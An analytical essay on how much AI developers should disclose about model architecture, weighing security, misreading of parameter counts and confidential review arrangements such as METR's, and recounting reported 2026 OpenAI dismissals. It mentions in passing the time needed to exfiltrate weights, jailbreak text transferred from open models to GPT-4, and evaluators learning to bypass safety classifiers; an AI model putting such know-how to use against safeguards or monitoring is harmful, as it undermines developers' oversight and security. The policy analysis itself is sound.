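Limits on outgoing traffic and on who can open the weight files protect a model's weights far better than withholding its parameter count. Knowing the count in advance would help a thief plan the copying. For example, if a closed model had 1.05 trillion parameters, like Mistral Large 4, stored at one byte each, copying the weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. But a rough count would be almost as useful to the thief as an exact one, and a thief who had reached the files could read their size directly.

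Attackers don't need to know a model's size to get around its safeguards either. Researchers have bypassed GPT-4's safeguards with text they developed on open models. Details of the architecture might help an attacker choose a more similar open model to practise on. Charnock and colleagues are more worried that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers could learn how to bypass them, and that an adversary could use those findings if they leaked. That is a good reason to guard information about safeguards, but it has little bearing on whether to disclose the number of layers.

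The argument about copying applies mainly to the detailed design and the training method. OpenAI still gave imitators useful information in the GPT-4 report, which showed that the company could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A competitor deciding whether to invest in a large model would probably find that as encouraging as a parameter count.

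Secrecy about a model's design is pointless once its weights are public, so a company gains little security by hiding a general design that others have published. This doesn't prove that publishing is safe, since people disagree about whether developers should release the weights of very capable models at all. Some providers may still see value in hiding a model's width, since most of them removed the control that researchers used to recover it in 2024.

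### A number that misleads

Another possible reason for secrecy is that the public would misread a headline number. OpenAI did not give this reason in the GPT-4 report. The closest recent equivalent is its reaction to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which made Astra's looped design public. According to Fortune (2026), several OpenAI researchers criticised the publication for causing undue alarm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

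The worry that a parameter count will mislead readers is reasonable, because they can easily mistake a total count for an active one. But unlike the other arguments for secrecy, this one gets weaker as a developer discloses more. It applies most to a rough size with no explanation, less to separate total and active counts, and hardly at all to a detailed design that experts can read and explain.

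Secrecy also doesn't prevent misleading numbers. Li's first estimate of GPT-5.5's size attracted attention despite its errors, and readers had no figure from OpenAI to compare it with. Informed people also interpreted the news about Astra very differently. Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". The newsletter Understanding AI cited an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Both could be right if a small change had a large effect or the improvement came mostly from training. Outsiders would have had a better chance of telling which explanation was correct if OpenAI had said how many layers the loop covered and how often it ran.

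### Six arrangements for limited disclosure

Developers can share a model's design with a limited audience instead of publishing it or telling nobody. METR's June 2025 paper *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* gives its views on which information helps outsiders see the risks. The arrangements below differ in who receives the information and how far anyone can check it.

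| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Range instead of a count | Customers or the public learn the approximate size | A regulator with the exact count; outsiders only roughly, by estimating the size |
| Disclosure to regulators only | Officials learn the count and a description of the design | The regulator, if it inspects the model or the records |
| Review under a confidentiality agreement | Named evaluators learn what the developer agrees to share | The evaluators, if they also see the model or the records |
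| Derived measure | The public learns a result, such as depth, but not the design | Anyone who can repeat the calculation, or a verifier who watches it |
| Secure computing environment | Evaluators learn the output of an agreed program | Anyone who trusts the chip and can inspect the program |
| Staff interviews and attestations | Evaluators learn what employees or the company tell them | Evaluators, by comparing answers with each other and with records |

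A range can be enough to answer an evaluator's question. Suppose a developer discloses that a model has between 25 and 50 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the main training run used between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. If the range were 50 to 100 billion, the result would be between 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the evaluator would need a more exact figure. Ranges fail when a threshold falls inside them, when they are as wide as the top one on the EU's Model Documentation Form, or when they cover only total parameters. Outsiders could also fail to detect a false range because their own estimates are so imprecise.

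Disclosing the figures only to a regulator with legal powers to demand and check them keeps them from the developer's rivals. This fails if the regulator never asks for the figures or lacks the staff to check them, and the public may not learn of either failure. The regulator could reduce this problem by announcing that it had checked a model's documentation, without publishing the contents. Independent researchers still couldn't use the figures in their own work.

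METR has defended confidential review, including the developer's right to check a report for trade secrets. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with third parties in confidence. METR can freely publish any part of an evaluation that depended only on information that has since become public. A developer that publishes a model's rough size or depth would therefore free its evaluators to publish conclusions that rely on that information.

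Evaluators have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) describes using six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and separate copies of its code for each evaluation, visible only to the people working on that evaluation. Staff have to avoid confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model, because denying access in one case would make silence in another revealing. They also may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, so a researcher who knew from such information that public speculation about a model's size was wrong couldn't correct it.

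These precautions don't remove the risk of a leak. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May they tried to reach METR's internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) reported that the attempt failed and that both incidents had limited consequences, but it treated them as near misses. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms on the developer's premises where evaluators can read documents. These safeguards take up the developer's staff time, although supervising the reading of a one-page description of a model's depth, loops and active parameters would probably take little. An evaluator who left without a copy might struggle to answer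 questions about it later.

The GPT-4 report uses a derived measure of training compute. Its charts of predicted performance put compute on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can see how well OpenAI's predictions from smaller models held up, but not how many operations any of the models took to train. Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's has the same weakness, which Redwood's proposal to use an open-weight model as the baseline would fix. A derived measure can still be too narrow, since an accurate depth figure doesn't show whether a company's agents share internal memory.

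**Secure computing environments.** An evaluator and a developer could agree on a short program that reads the model's files inside a protected area of a chip, counts the active parameters and layer runs, and outputs only whether they exceed an agreed limit. The evaluator would never see the files. This should take far less computation than proving that a model produced a particular answer. Charnock and colleagues write that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before they can be used reliably at scale, and that some secure enclaves need all parties online at the same time.

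The result would describe only the files that the developer loaded, so the evaluator would also need to confirm that the public service ran the same files, for example by comparing hashes. For a looped model, the program would need to read the number of loops from the settings in use, because a developer might be able to change that number without changing the weights. These checks would not show how many tokens the developer had trained the model on.

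In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR paired each assurance from OpenAI with the assumption it supported. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any techniques or tools known to drastically improve performance, which helped support METR's assumption that its results were consistent with OpenAI's own evidence. Readers can therefore see which part of the assessment would fail if an assurance were false. METR also extrapolated that the time horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months. For the assumptions behind that forecast, METR wrote in the published table only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

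A company can give an assurance that is true but leaves out something important, or the person who signs it may not know the whole answer. Interviews with several employees reduce both problems, but only if those employees know what they are allowed to say and aren't afraid to say it.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them say OpenAI gave their contact with outside safety organisations as the reason.

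Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

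Wang gave a different account, as Understanding AI reported. She wrote that OpenAI's only stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she had told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Still, she warned that the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

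OpenAI disputes the researchers' version. It said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The statement gave no details of what the researchers had done. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond that.

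Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. Understanding AI still treated the question as open some weeks later.

Evaluators can be affected whichever account is true. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but nobody outside the company knows what they let employees tell evaluators. If METR asks an OpenAI engineer how many times a model runs its looped layers, and the engineer is unsure whether the answer is confidential, they may refuse or pass the question to a lawyer who replies only that there has been no important change. METR then couldn't tell whether the number was a trade secret or the engineer was being careful. Redwood's idea of verifying depth figures by interviewing employees depends heavily on staff feeling able to answer. The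 three researchers said in their letter to OpenAI that the dismissals were already discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely, but nobody has measured such an effect.

Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was still committed to bringing in third-party evaluators. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, carried out by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research. So the relationship had not ended, though the testing may have begun before the dismissals.

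The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, and OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. For architecture, a short rule could list what staff may tell an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, such as the active parameter count, the number of layers and loops, and whether agents share internal memory. It could also name who approves further disclosure and require a written record of what staff shared. An evaluator who knew the rule could tell whether a refusal came from policy or from an employee's nervousness, and could say which in its report.
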